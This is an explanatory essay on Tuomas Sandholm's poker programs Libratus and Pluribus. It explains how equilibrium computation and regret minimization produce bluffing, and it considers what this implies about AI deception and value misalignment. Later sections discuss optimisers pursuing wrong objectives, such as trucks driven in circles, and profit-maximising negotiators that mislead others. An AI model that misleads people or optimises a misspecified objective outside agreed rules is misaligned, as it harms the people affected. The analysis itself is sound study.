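# Tuomas Sandholm on AI that bluffs, and what it implies about AI deception

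## Sandholm's poker programs and the problem of hidden information

Tuomas Sandholm is a Finnish computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on computational game theory, the study of how to compute good decisions when the outcome also depends on what other people decide. He and Noam Brown, then a doctoral student, built two well-known poker programs. Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player poker in January 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Both programs bluff: they sometimes bet with a weak hand so that an opponent with a stronger hand may fold. Nobody programmed them to bluff, and writers on the risks of AI have since cited them as evidence that AI systems learn to deceive. The strength of that evidence depends largely on what sort of game poker is and what playing it well requires.

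Sandholm came to poker from markets and negotiation. His main doctoral project was an automated negotiating system that divided up trucking jobs, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2007) reported. He later founded CombineNet, an electronic auction company, and joined Carnegie Mellon in 2001. Aupperlee (2021), in *Fang, Sandholm Honored for Significant Contributions to AI*, reports that more than $60 billion in trade passed through the company's 800 large auctions. An algorithm from his team has also planned the US national kidney exchange since 2010, according to the Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives*. In the exchange, patients whose willing donors do not match them receive kidneys from other patients' donors.

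The poker research began around 2004 with much smaller versions of the casino game, such as the one in Gilpin and Sandholm (2005), *Optimal Rhode Island Hold'em Poker*. At the time, Sandholm did not expect a computer to beat the best humans, "at least not in my lifetime", he later told Fortune (2017). Two companies he founded now apply the laboratory's game-solving technology. Strategic Machine applies it to gaming, business and medicine, and Strategy Robot to defence and intelligence. Both hold exclusive licences, as Facebook AI (2019) noted when it announced Pluribus.

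### Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em

"Heads-up" means that two people play. In the version that researchers use, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips. Before the betting begins, one player must put 50 chips into the pot (the small blind) and the other must put in 100 (the big blind), so there is always something to win. Each player then receives two cards that the other cannot see, and a round of betting follows. A player can fold (give up the pot), call (match what the opponent has put in) or raise (put in more). "No-limit" means that a player can raise by as much as all their remaining chips. Three cards then go face up on the table for both players to use, and the players bet again. They bet a third time after a fourth shared card and a final time after a fifth.

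A player can win the pot in two ways. If neither player folds, each makes the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five on the table, and the better hand wins. If one player folds, the other wins whatever cards they hold, which is why a bluff can work.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain that researchers prefer two-player no-limit hold'em because players can't collude and a weak third player can't cause a mediocre player to win. The game has about 1 followed by 161 zeros decision points. Limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 1 followed by 13 zeros, and researchers had already computed near-perfect play for it.

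### Strategies, beliefs and equilibrium

Poker is an imperfect-information game because some players know things that others do not, such as their own cards, whereas chess is a perfect-information game because both players see the whole board. Sandholm used rock-paper-scissors to explain the related terms in *Tuomas Sandholm*, a 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

If player one chooses first in rock-paper-scissors and hides the choice, player two must choose without knowing whether it was rock, paper or scissors. Those three situations form one information set, which is the set of all situations a player cannot tell apart given what that player has seen. In hold'em, a player who has just looked at two kings is in an information set of 1,225 situations, one for each pair of cards the opponent could have drawn from the other fifty.

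A strategy, one of what Sandholm calls "contingency plans", is a complete plan for what to do in every situation a player could face. A player who cannot tell two situations apart must follow the same instruction in both, so a strategy has one instruction for each information set. In a mixed strategy, the instruction can be to choose between actions at random, with fixed probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the sensible strategy is to play each option with probability one third.

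In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any strategy other than an even mix of the three options. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side wins, the other loses. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper then wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter. Against an even mix, no strategy does better than break even on average. If both players use the even mix, their strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

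In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in each seat. In rock-paper-scissors, that player will not win on average either, but in poker an opponent's mistakes cost them money even against someone who is not looking for mistakes. This is why Sandholm could tell Fridman that the approach needed no data on how anyone had played before. His group has also worked on opponent modelling, which adjusts play to a particular opponent's observed habits, but he left it switched off in Libratus. Exploiting those habits means leaving the equilibrium, and the professionals were experts at taking advantage of that.

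An equilibrium also determines what each player should believe. If player one's strategy is to make each of the three hidden choices equally often, player two should give each a probability of one third. In poker, a player should start by treating every pair of unseen cards as equally likely, then update those beliefs after each bet. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to have a strong or a weak hand, and their strategy is to bet every strong hand and one in four weak hands. After a bet, the probability that the hand is strong rises from one half to four fifths.

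### Why a poker position cannot be solved on its own

A chess player can work out the best move in an endgame from the board alone, without knowing how the pieces got there or which openings the players passed up. In poker, the same cards with the same pot can be worth more or less depending on what each player thinks the other holds. Sandholm's example in the interview is that a player with a bad hand is much better off if the opponent thinks it is good, and a player with a good hand is better off if the opponent thinks it is bad.

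Those beliefs come from the strategy for the whole game, including parts the players never reach. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a toy game called Coin Toss. A coin lands heads or tails with equal chance, and only player one sees it. Player one can sell the coin, which brings in 50 cents if it shows heads and costs 50 cents if it shows tails. Otherwise player one plays on, and player two has to guess how the coin landed. Player two wins a dollar from player one if the guess is right and loses a dollar if it is wrong.

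If player two always guesses heads, player one sells for 50 cents when the coin lands heads, plays on and wins a dollar when it lands tails, and averages 75 cents. If player two always guesses tails, player one averages 25 cents. Player two's best plan is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Playing on is then worth the same to player one as selling, whichever way the coin landed, and player one's average falls to zero.

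If the sale prices are reversed, so that selling earns player one 50 cents on tails and loses 50 cents on heads, player two should now guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the coin, stakes and choices in the guessing stage are the same. The right guessing strategy depends on the price of an option that player one has already turned down, so no one could find it by studying the guessing stage alone.

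Poker has this property on a vast scale. A program cannot work out the right bet from the cards in front of it alone, because the bet's value depends on what it would have done with other cards. The methods that worked for chess and Go do not work for poker unchanged, and for years poker programs lost to the best human players.

### Three matches against professionals

Luck dominates poker in the short run, so most of the effort in a test goes into removing its effect. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, while players usually use big blinds per 100 hands. A win rate of 10 in the researchers' unit equals 1 big blind per 100 hands.

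Sandholm's first big test at no-limit poker ended in a loss. Claudico, which he built with Brown and Sam Ganzfried, played 80,000 hands against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015. The organisers used duplicate deals so that neither side could profit from a run of good cards. The professionals formed two pairs, with partners in separate rooms, and Claudico played against each partner with the cards the other partner held. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands.

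Carnegie Mellon's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called this a "statistical tie" because the lead did not reach the customary 95% significance level. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015) called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans" and noted that the lead did reach the 90% level. Ganzfried's reading is better, because narrowly missing a threshold does not show that the two sides were equal, and three of the four professionals finished ahead. He also found that Claudico had plans for only a limited number of bet sizes and rounded any other bet to one of them, so its estimate of the pot could be wrong. In one hand it put in nearly 10,000 chips, acted as though it had put in about 7,000, and folded.

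In January 2017, at the same casino, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Les, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the heads-up game. Sandholm thought Libratus had about an even chance of winning, while betting sites made it a four-to-one or five-to-one underdog. The $200,000 purse gave the players good reason to try. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and they divided the remaining $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer among them.

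Brown and Sandholm set most of the other conditions in the humans' favour, so that a win for the program would be hard to explain away. The professionals chose the schedule and could take as long as they liked over a decision. Every evening they received the full record of the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had folded, and could analyse it with any software or outside help. They shared their findings and coordinated their attempts to probe the program with odd bet sizes. Libratus ignored how long they took to act. They could use its timing, but its designers had made sure that this did not depend on its private cards, so during a hand the professionals could learn about those cards only from its bets.

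Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, and beat each of the four players individually. It won $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, though no real money changed hands at the table. The university's later release, by Spice (2017), *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, gives the margin as 14.7 big blinds "per game", which is a hundred times too large because a game here is one hand. The p-value was 0.0002, meaning that if the two sides had been equally good, a margin this large would occur about twice in 10,000 such matches. The calculation treats every hand as independent, which is not quite right because both sides kept adjusting during the match, but the margin is so large that this matters little.

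Pluribus did not have the guarantee that comes with two players. A game with more players can have many equilibria, and if each player picks a strategy from a different one, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, illustrate this with players who each choose a spot on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space people evenly, and players who choose among them separately will probably end up unevenly spaced. With three or more players, some can also team up against others. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped equilibrium as the goal for six-player poker and judged the program only by whether it beat elite humans in practice.

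Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The humans played under aliases and did not know one another's identities, but nobody disguised which player was the program, according to *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). To compensate for the small number of hands, Brown and Sandholm applied a statistical correction that subtracts an estimate of good and bad luck from each result. Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths.

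That is a high win rate against professionals, but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus. The win rate was a little under two standard errors above zero. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only for a positive win rate, and got a p-value of 0.028. A two-tailed test on the same data would give about 0.056, just short of significance.

The results from the second format support those from the first. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. Together they lost 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.014, though Ferguson's loss alone was not statistically significant. Facebook AI later added a third player, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of the game. He lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 1, which is indistinguishable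 from breaking even.

Programs have since mastered other games with hidden information, including Stratego, a board wargame in which each side hides the identity of its pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reported that a program from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and three other universities beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to one, with four draws. Like Libratus and Pluribus, the program learned by playing against itself.

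## How computing an equilibrium produces bluffs

In an equilibrium strategy, bluffing comes down to the share of weak hands with which a player should bet, though players often describe it as a matter of nerve and reading faces. A game small enough to solve by hand shows where that share comes from.

### A betting game solved by hand

The pot holds 1 chip. One player, the bettor, has a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose if the players compare cards. The two are equally likely, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 1 chip. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 chip, and then the better hand takes the whole pot.

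The bettor should always bet a winning hand. Betting it earns 1 chip if the opponent folds and 2 if the opponent calls, whereas checking never earns more than 1. The remaining unknowns are how often the bettor should bet a losing hand and how often the opponent should call.

An opponent who calls risks 1 chip to win 2, the chip in the pot and the chip the bettor just bet. If a fraction q of all bets are bluffs, calling earns 2q − (1 − q) on average, and folding earns nothing. Calling and folding earn the same when q is one third. The bettor bets every winning hand, so betting half of the losing hands makes one bet in three a bluff.

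Checking a losing hand earns the bettor nothing. Betting it wins 1 chip if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls, so betting and checking earn the same on average when the opponent calls half the time.

Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, call this reasoning the Indifference Principle. If the bettor bluffed less than half the time, the opponent would do best to fold to every bet, and the bettor could then profit by bluffing more. If the bettor bluffed more than half the time, the opponent would do best to call every bet, and the bettor should then stop bluffing. When the bettor bluffs exactly half the time, neither player has a reason to change.

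At the equilibrium, the bettor earns an average of 1.5 chips with a winning hand and nothing with a losing hand, which averages to 0.75 overall. A bettor who never bluffs averages only 0.5, because an opponent who knows this folds to every bet. A bettor who always bluffs also averages 0.5, because the opponent calls every bet, so the bettor gains 2 chips with a winning hand and loses 1 with a losing hand.

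The extra quarter of a chip comes from the winning hands, since the bluffs themselves break even. An opponent who knows that some bets are bluffs has to call some of the time, and the bettor's good hands win more from those calls.

How often to bluff depends on the size of the bet. In Ferguson and Ferguson's general solution, if winning and losing hands are still equally likely, the bettor should bluff with a fraction of losing hands equal to the bet divided by the pot plus the bet. That is a third of losing hands for a bet of half the pot and two thirds for a bet of twice the pot. A bigger bet gives the opponent worse odds for calling, so the bettor can bluff more often.

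The opponent's beliefs follow from the same numbers. In 100 hands, the bettor bets all of the roughly 50 winning hands and 25 of the roughly 50 losing ones, so 50 of the 75 bets come from winning hands. By Bayes' rule, a bet should raise the opponent's estimated chance of facing a winning hand from one half to two thirds, which matches the actual frequency. A bluff can still make the opponent fold when calling would have won, but an opponent who knows the bettor's strategy isn't wrong about the odds.

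### Regret minimization finds the bluff

Libratus and Pluribus used counterfactual regret minimization instead of solving equations like these. It is a self-play algorithm that shifts probability towards actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) defines the regret for an action as what it would have earned minus what the player's actual choice earned. The algorithm adds up these regrets over many rounds. In the next round it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If no action has a positive total, it gives every action equal probability.

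In the betting game, a bettor and an opponent who both choose between their options with equal probability are already at the equilibrium, so this example starts instead with a bettor who never bluffs and an opponent who always folds. Each round consists of one winning hand, which the bettor always bets, and one losing hand, and the regrets use average results, so luck plays no part.

| Round | Chance of bluffing | Chance of calling | Chips a bluff would earn | Chips calling would earn |
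|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | −1/2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In round 1 the bettor checks the losing hand and earns nothing. A bluff would have earned a chip, because the opponent was folding to every bet. Bluffing is now the only action with positive regret, so in round 2 the bettor bluffs with every losing hand. Calling in round 1 would have lost the opponent a chip, so the opponent has no positive regrets and chooses evenly between calling and folding.

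Over the next three rounds, calling does better than the opponent's even mix, and the total regret for not calling rises from −1 to one half. From round 5 the opponent calls every bet. Each bluff then loses the bettor a chip, so the regret for not checking builds up and the bettor bluffs half the time, then a quarter of the time, then never. Once the bluffs stop, the opponent's calls lose money, and in later rounds the opponent gradually goes back to folding more often.

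These strategies keep swinging from round to round, but their average over all the rounds converges to a Nash equilibrium, as Neller and Lanctot explain it does in any two-player zero-sum game. In this game, the equilibrium is bluffing half the time and calling half the time. Bluffing appeared after a single round, even though the algorithm has no rule about bluffing and only compares how many chips each action would have earned.

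In a game with many decisions, the algorithm keeps separate regrets for each information set. It weights each result by how likely the cards and the other player's choices were to lead there. So in round 6, a bluff the bettor makes half the time counts for half as much in the opponent's sums.

Brown gave Hernandez (2019) a similar account of Pluribus's training for *Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ*. When a bet with a weak hand made an opponent fold, the program became more likely to bet such hands later. He told her that bluffing is "really about math", although people think of it as a human skill that depends on looking into someone's eyes.

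### How Libratus scaled this up

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is far too large for a program to go through every decision even once. Brown and Sandholm (2017) therefore had Libratus solve a simplified version first. That version allowed only a limited set of bet sizes, and it treated similar hands as the same only in the last two betting rounds. It sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups on the third round, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million on the fourth.

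The solution to this simplified game is the blueprint strategy, which Libratus computed before play started. It played simulated hands against itself, choosing actions at random at first. In each hand it tried every action for one player and sampled the other player's actions, then swapped the roles. Later it mostly skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the calculation about three times faster.

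Libratus played directly from the blueprint only in the early betting rounds. By the third round, it had switched to subgame solving, recomputing a more exact strategy for the part of the game the players had reached. The calculation covered all the hands Libratus could hold, given how it had played so far, so it produced bluffing frequencies for the current pot and shared cards.

But as the Coin Toss game showed, a program can go wrong if it considers only the part of the game it has reached. Brown and Sandholm dealt with this by adding a choice to the calculation. With each possible hand, the opponent can either play on or take a fixed payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of that hand's value. The payment corresponds to the price at which player one could have sold the coin. Libratus then searches for a strategy that makes playing on no more attractive than taking the payment.

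They proved that if every estimate is within some margin of the true value, then against the worst possible opponent, the method's new strategy loses at most twice that margin more than the best strategy for that part of the game would. But when Libratus first reached the third round, it used an older method with no such guarantee, because that method did well in practice and needed less preparation.

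When the opponent chose a bet size that was missing from the simplified game, Libratus added that exact bet and solved again. Claudico had instead rounded such bets to a size in its own simplified game. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes at random by up to 8% in either direction from hand to hand, so the professionals kept facing unfamiliar amounts.

Subgame solving made Libratus much stronger. In tests against Baby Tartanian8, the group's leading program from 2016, the blueprint alone lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15, so the two were about equal. The version with subgame solving that later played the professionals won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

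A third part of Libratus repaired the blueprint overnight. On the first betting round, the program still rounded unfamiliar bets, so the professionals could look for bet sizes it handled badly. Each evening it picked out sizes they had used often that were far from any in the blueprint. It computed responses to those sizes and added the responses that were ready by morning. In *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning*, Sandholm stresses that these repairs moved the program closer to equilibrium, so they worked against any opponent.

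### Why Libratus did not model its opponents

Libratus used the professionals' bets to find gaps in its own strategy, but it mostly did not look for their weaknesses. The small betting game shows the potential gain and the risk of opponent modelling. Suppose the opponent calls only 40% of bets. A bettor who keeps to the equilibrium still averages 0.75 chips, while one who notices the habit and bluffs with every losing hand averages 0.8. But if the opponent catches on, or was folding too often on purpose, and starts calling everything, the second bettor's average falls to 0.5, which makes the possible loss 0.25 chips for a gain of 0.05.

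Departing from the equilibrium can be worth the risk against weak players who don't adjust. Sandholm said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his group has worked on a hybrid that starts from the equilibrium strategy and gradually moves away from it as it gathers data on an opponent. He didn't use it against the four professionals because they had too few weaknesses to justify the risk.

One small exception was that some of the overnight repairs assumed an opponent would use one particular bet size, and Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could count as exploiting the opponent. The program used those repairs only if the opponent chose that size most of the time.

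When Fridman asked whether Libratus modelled its opponent's beliefs, Sandholm said that it did, but that the beliefs were "output, not input", meaning that the equilibrium calculation produced them. Libratus's bluffs therefore did not depend on predicting what Jason Les or Dong Kim was likely to fall for.

### How Pluribus hides its hand

Pluribus also began with a blueprint from self-play, this time among six copies of the program. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time, according to figures from its designers quoted in *Let's Read*, a reader's walk-through of the research. Pluribus used the blueprint for the first betting round, then searched for a better strategy in real time in later rounds.

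With six players, the program could not always search to the end of a hand. Where it stopped, it let the players choose among several ways of continuing instead of assuming they would all play in one fixed way. Sandholm explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that this keeps a program from overestimating how well it will do after the point where its search ends.

A program that chose its bets by considering only the cards it held would soon reveal them to its opponents. If it bet only with its best hands, opponents would fold whenever it bet. To avoid this, Pluribus first calculates how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each hand it could hold. It then computes what it would do with every one of those hands, balancing strong hands against bluffs, before taking the action for the hand it has. In the small betting game, this would mean deciding to "bet every winning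 hand and half the losing ones" before looking at the cards.

Among the professionals, Ferguson said it was hard to pin the program down on any kind of hand, and Les called it "a much more efficient bluffer than most humans" (Synced, 2019). These are players' impressions, not counts of how often it bluffed, but they fit what the method should produce.

Hernandez describes a hand from the match in which Pluribus bluffed through three rounds. Pluribus held the ace and two of clubs, a fairly weak hand, and raised to $250 in tournament chips. Two players called, which made the pot $800. The first three shared cards were the jack of spades, the five of diamonds and the king of clubs. Pluribus had no pair, but it bet $800, and only Linus Loeliger called. The fourth card, the three of hearts, ended its chance of a flush and left it needing a four to make a straight. It bet $2,400, and Loeliger called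 again.

The last card was the eight of spades, which did not help Pluribus. It bet its remaining $6,550. Loeliger held the king and ten of diamonds, which gave him a pair of kings and the better hand, but he folded.

The bets are close to those in the worked example. The first two bets after the shared cards appeared were exactly the size of the pot, and the last was a little smaller than the $7,200 already in the pot. Loeliger had to risk $6,550 to win $13,750, so calling would have been profitable if Pluribus was bluffing more than about 32% of the time, compared with one third in the small game. If Pluribus was bluffing at about that rate, folding a pair of kings was not a mistake, because calling would have earned about the same on average.

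A player who starts a bluff shouldn't always continue it in later rounds. Ferguson and Ferguson extended their model to several rounds of betting. With pot-sized bets, a player who bluffs in the next-to-last round and gets called should bluff again in the last round only two times in five. Their model leaves out new cards that change the hands, so it doesn't give Pluribus's exact odds, but it shows why a good player abandons many bluffs partway through.

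### What people supplied

Nobody explicitly taught these programs to bluff, but people gave them the rules of poker and the goal of maximising their winnings. Those rules and that goal are enough to make bluffing worthwhile, as the small example shows. The designers also chose an algorithm that looks for strategies an opponent cannot exploit, and a player who never bluffs is easy to exploit.

Brown and Sandholm also gave Libratus some knowledge of how others play. They write that its techniques use no human data, but Sandholm told the Lex Fridman Podcast that its menu of bet sizes was "largely based on how humans and other AIs" had played. According to their published account, most of the sizes came from earlier poker programs, and an automatic method chose some of those used early in a hand. The menu didn't specify which hands to bluff with or how often, but it affected the result because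 the right bluffing frequency depends on the size of the bet.

The evidence for Pluribus's bluffing frequencies is that the program won. Nobody can say they are the correct ones, because self-play with six players is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

### Bluffing in other games

Later programs bluff by other methods. Sandholm and Brian Zhang built Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, a version in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Some earlier programs for chess with hidden pieces assumed that the opponent could see everything, which leaves no reason to bluff. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) note in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that Obscuro can bluff because it reasons about what the opponent might believe. It beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4. It also played better when they limited how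 much it randomised, so strong play with hidden information does not always need as much randomising as the theory allows.

In Liar's Poker, players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden numbers. If all the others challenge a bid, the bidder may make one new, higher bid. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2025) trained a neural network called Solly by self-play. In three-player games, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, while each of its expert human opponents rebid in about 8%. Dewey and colleagues take this as a sign that Solly bluffed more, although a player can also rebid with a strong hand. Solly finished ahead of the humans over 100 three-player hands, but by too little to rule out luck.

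Solly also played 1,000 hands against each of two general-purpose language models, winning 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. Those models bid according to the probabilities and generally took other players' bids at face value. Solly had learned to bluff by playing billions of hands of this one game, in which bluffing helps a player win.

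## What Sandholm says about bluffing and about the risks of AI

Sandholm describes bluffing as a result of solving the game. Two days after Libratus finished its match, Eadicicco (2017) asked him in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer* how he had taught the program to bluff. "Bluffing is not really programmed in," he answered. The algorithm takes the rules of the game and produces a strategy that includes bluffing and "understanding the opponent's bluffing".

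Sandholm doesn't regard his poker programs as machine learning. On a Dell Technologies podcast, he told host Jessica Chobot that they had never seen a human or another AI play. When she asked whether they worked by trial and error, he said it was "more sophisticated" than that. In his terms, machine learning draws on past experience, while computational game theory works out from the rules how players should act in the future. He is right that Libratus did not pick up bluffing from people. But its algorithm made bluffs more likely after rounds in which they would have been profitable, so it is fair to say that the program learned to bluff by playing against itself.

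In *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (2017) answered questions from Reddit users in December 2017, without signing their answers individually. They said Libratus did not look for tells, the habits that give away a player's hand, and that professionals could hide theirs by wearing a bag over their heads. They said it also never looked at its opponents' cards, even when a hand ended with the cards face up. They thought it far more important that the program had no tells of its own, such as "the bot never bluffing". On this account, the program bluffs so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

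Some of the resulting plays surprised Sandholm. Libratus sometimes re-raised an opponent with weak cards. Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up* repeats his remark to the Washington Post that he would teach his ten-year-old daughter not to play that way. He added that the move is good because it "helps to catch bluffs".

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips after the opponent's raise, and raising again costs the program 15. Raising makes money if the opponent folds more than 60% of the time, even if the program loses all 15 chips whenever the opponent continues. An opponent who often raises as a bluff may well fold that often. Calling with very weak cards would be worse, because they could lose even to the opponent's bluffs.

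When Pluribus appeared in 2019, Sandholm told Hernandez that earlier programs could bluff too, but that bluffing is much harder against several opponents. A bluff works only if everyone folds, so its chance of success drops from 50% against one opponent who folds half the time to about 3% against five who each independently fold half the time. Real players would each call less often, knowing that someone else might call, but the bettor still needs all of them to fold.

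In the same interview, he spoke of deception as something the other player might do, saying that a poker player has to consider "whether your adversary is trying to deceive you". In 2018 he said that a player with a bad hand is much better off if the opponent thinks the hand is good, which comes closer to describing deception by the program itself. He was explaining why the value of a poker position depends on beliefs, and he did not discuss whether causing a false belief is dishonest.

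### Uses outside poker

Sandholm treats poker as a benchmark for algorithms he wants to use elsewhere. He told Eadicicco that these uses include business negotiation, military planning, cybersecurity, finance and some medical treatment planning. In many of these settings, people have reasons to withhold information. In SiliconANGLE's *An AI supercomputer beat humans at poker* (2017), he said he "wouldn't want to" disclose all of his own strategic information even if he could.

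Sandholm thinks current methods fail to account for how competitors will respond. He told Chobot that pricing software, for example, assumes competitors will leave their prices alone. Suppose two shops each sell 100 units at $10 that cost them $6 each, making $400 per shop. One shop's software predicts that cutting its price to $9 would raise sales to 160 units and profit to $480. But if the rival also cuts its price to $9 and each shop sells 110 units, each makes $330. A game-theoretic program would include the rival's response in the calculation.

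He has also suggested uses that don't require bluffing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he proposed that companies with fleets of self-driving cars could negotiate in advance which car goes first when two lanes merge. One company might give way in some situations in exchange for priority in others, and the cars could then merge at full speed.

Sandholm and Brown thought some real-world uses could take 10 years and others 50. They thought the main difficulty was turning a real situation into a model with clearly defined actions and payoffs. Poker's rules define both, but a company in a negotiation may not know all its options or how much the other side values a deal. A year later, Sandholm told Fridman there were "almost no applications yet". He expected automated systems to propose military and business strategies, but called this "more of a belief than a substantiated fact".

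### People choose the ends

In *Lessons from Tuomas Sandholm*, Buteau quotes a 2017 interview in which Sandholm described the line between human and machine work as "modeling versus solving". People describe the situation and what they want from it, and the algorithm finds the best way to get it. Sandholm gave the kidney exchange as an example when the writer Maria Konnikova visited him for Undark's *The Deck Is Not Rigged* (2020). People must decide whether the exchange should arrange as many transplants as possible or accept fewer to be fairer, and whether children should have priority.

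Suppose one plan gives three patients eight more years of life each, and another gives two patients fifteen more years each. The first plan is better if the aim is to maximise transplants, and the second if the aim is to maximise total years of life (30 versus 24). An algorithm can find the best plan for either aim, but it can't determine which aim is right.

Under the same division, Sandholm and Brown chose the goal of winning chips, and the algorithm found bluffing as a means to it. That is harmless in poker, where the rules allow bluffing. But someone using such a program to negotiate might want a good price without misleading the other side. Honesty would then have to be part of the goal or the permitted actions, because a program that only maximises profit does not take it into account.

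### Rules that make honesty pay

Sandholm has also worked on the opposite problem, mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested players produce a desired result. He told Fridman that designers usually try to make things easy for participants by making truth-telling the best strategy.

A sealed-bid auction is a standard example. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder. If the winner pays their own bid, an honest bid of $100 can't earn a profit, so the bidder should bid less. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, the honest bid is the best strategy. A bid of $80 would not lower the price if it won, and it would lose to a rival's bid of $90, when an honest bid would have won at a profit of $10. Bidding $120 changes the outcome only if a rival bids between $100 and $120, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth.

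The bidder is equally selfish in both auctions. Only the rules differ, and they determine whether the bidder benefits from hiding the item's true value. Poker's rules reward hiding information, and Libratus computed good play under those rules.

Sandholm acknowledges that rules that reward honesty are hard to design in practice. He had a small role in the US government's radio spectrum auctions, where excellent economists designed the rules and tens of billions of dollars were at stake. Truthful bidding was still not the best strategy, and he said nobody knew even one optimal way to bid.

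Rules that encourage honesty can't always achieve everything a designer wants. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for something and a buyer would pay $50. Both have a reason to misstate their limits, and if the seller insists on $55, they miss a deal that would have helped both. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under standard conditions, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens. Sandholm's response is automated mechanism design, in which a computer designs rules for one specific setting at a time. This can work because some individual settings can still have a solution even though the theorem rules one out for the whole class.

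His kidney exchange has also had an honesty problem among its human users. Coconote's *Game Theory, AI, and Kidney Exchange* (2025), machine-made notes on a long interview with Sandholm, records that hospitals often "cheat" by matching some of their patients internally first. This leaves fewer pairs for the exchange, and some patients elsewhere may miss a match. According to the notes, he has proposed a credit system to give hospitals better incentives, but only as a concept.

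### The trucks that drove in circles

In December 2018, Fridman asked Sandholm about value misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues an objective that differs from what people want. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had both told Fridman they were very concerned that AI could threaten human existence. Sandholm called misalignment "a fairly theoretical worry" and said he had not seen it in any of his many real applications.

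The closest he had come was an argument in the late 1980s, when he was building systems to plan truck routes. Someone who had heard that companies should keep their assets in use suggested making that the objective. Sandholm showed him that the best solution would then be to fill the trucks and drive them in circles, which would keep them in use 100% of the time but deliver nothing. The team never adopted the objective.

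He accepted the principle behind the worry. If the objective is wrong, he said, an AI will optimise it "to the hilt" and do more harm than a person who pursues it half-heartedly and with some common sense. But he claimed that this had not caused trouble in practice.

Sandholm's record is evidence about optimisation systems like his own, where people write down an explicit objective and an expert can work out what it would lead to before anyone acts on the results. The truck story turned out well because he did this. His record is weaker evidence about systems whose objectives are harder to state, or whose plans are too complicated for anyone to see the flaw.

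Sandholm told Fridman that his own methods partly share this second problem. An equilibrium strategy comes with a provable guarantee of quality, whereas with deep learning "you kind of cross your fingers". But he added that people may find the strategy as hard to understand as a neural network. The guarantee also covers only the game as people have modelled it. In the truck problem, a plan proven optimal for the wrong objective, using the trucks as much as possible, would still send them in circles.

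### A safer world, and two larger fears

Sandholm was "much more optimistic" about AI's benefits than worried about its harms, and he pointed to his own results. He said that hundreds of people were alive because of the kidney exchange and that running it had created jobs in hospitals. CombineNet's auctions had made the spending they handled 12.6% more efficient, partly by reducing the distance trucks drove empty.

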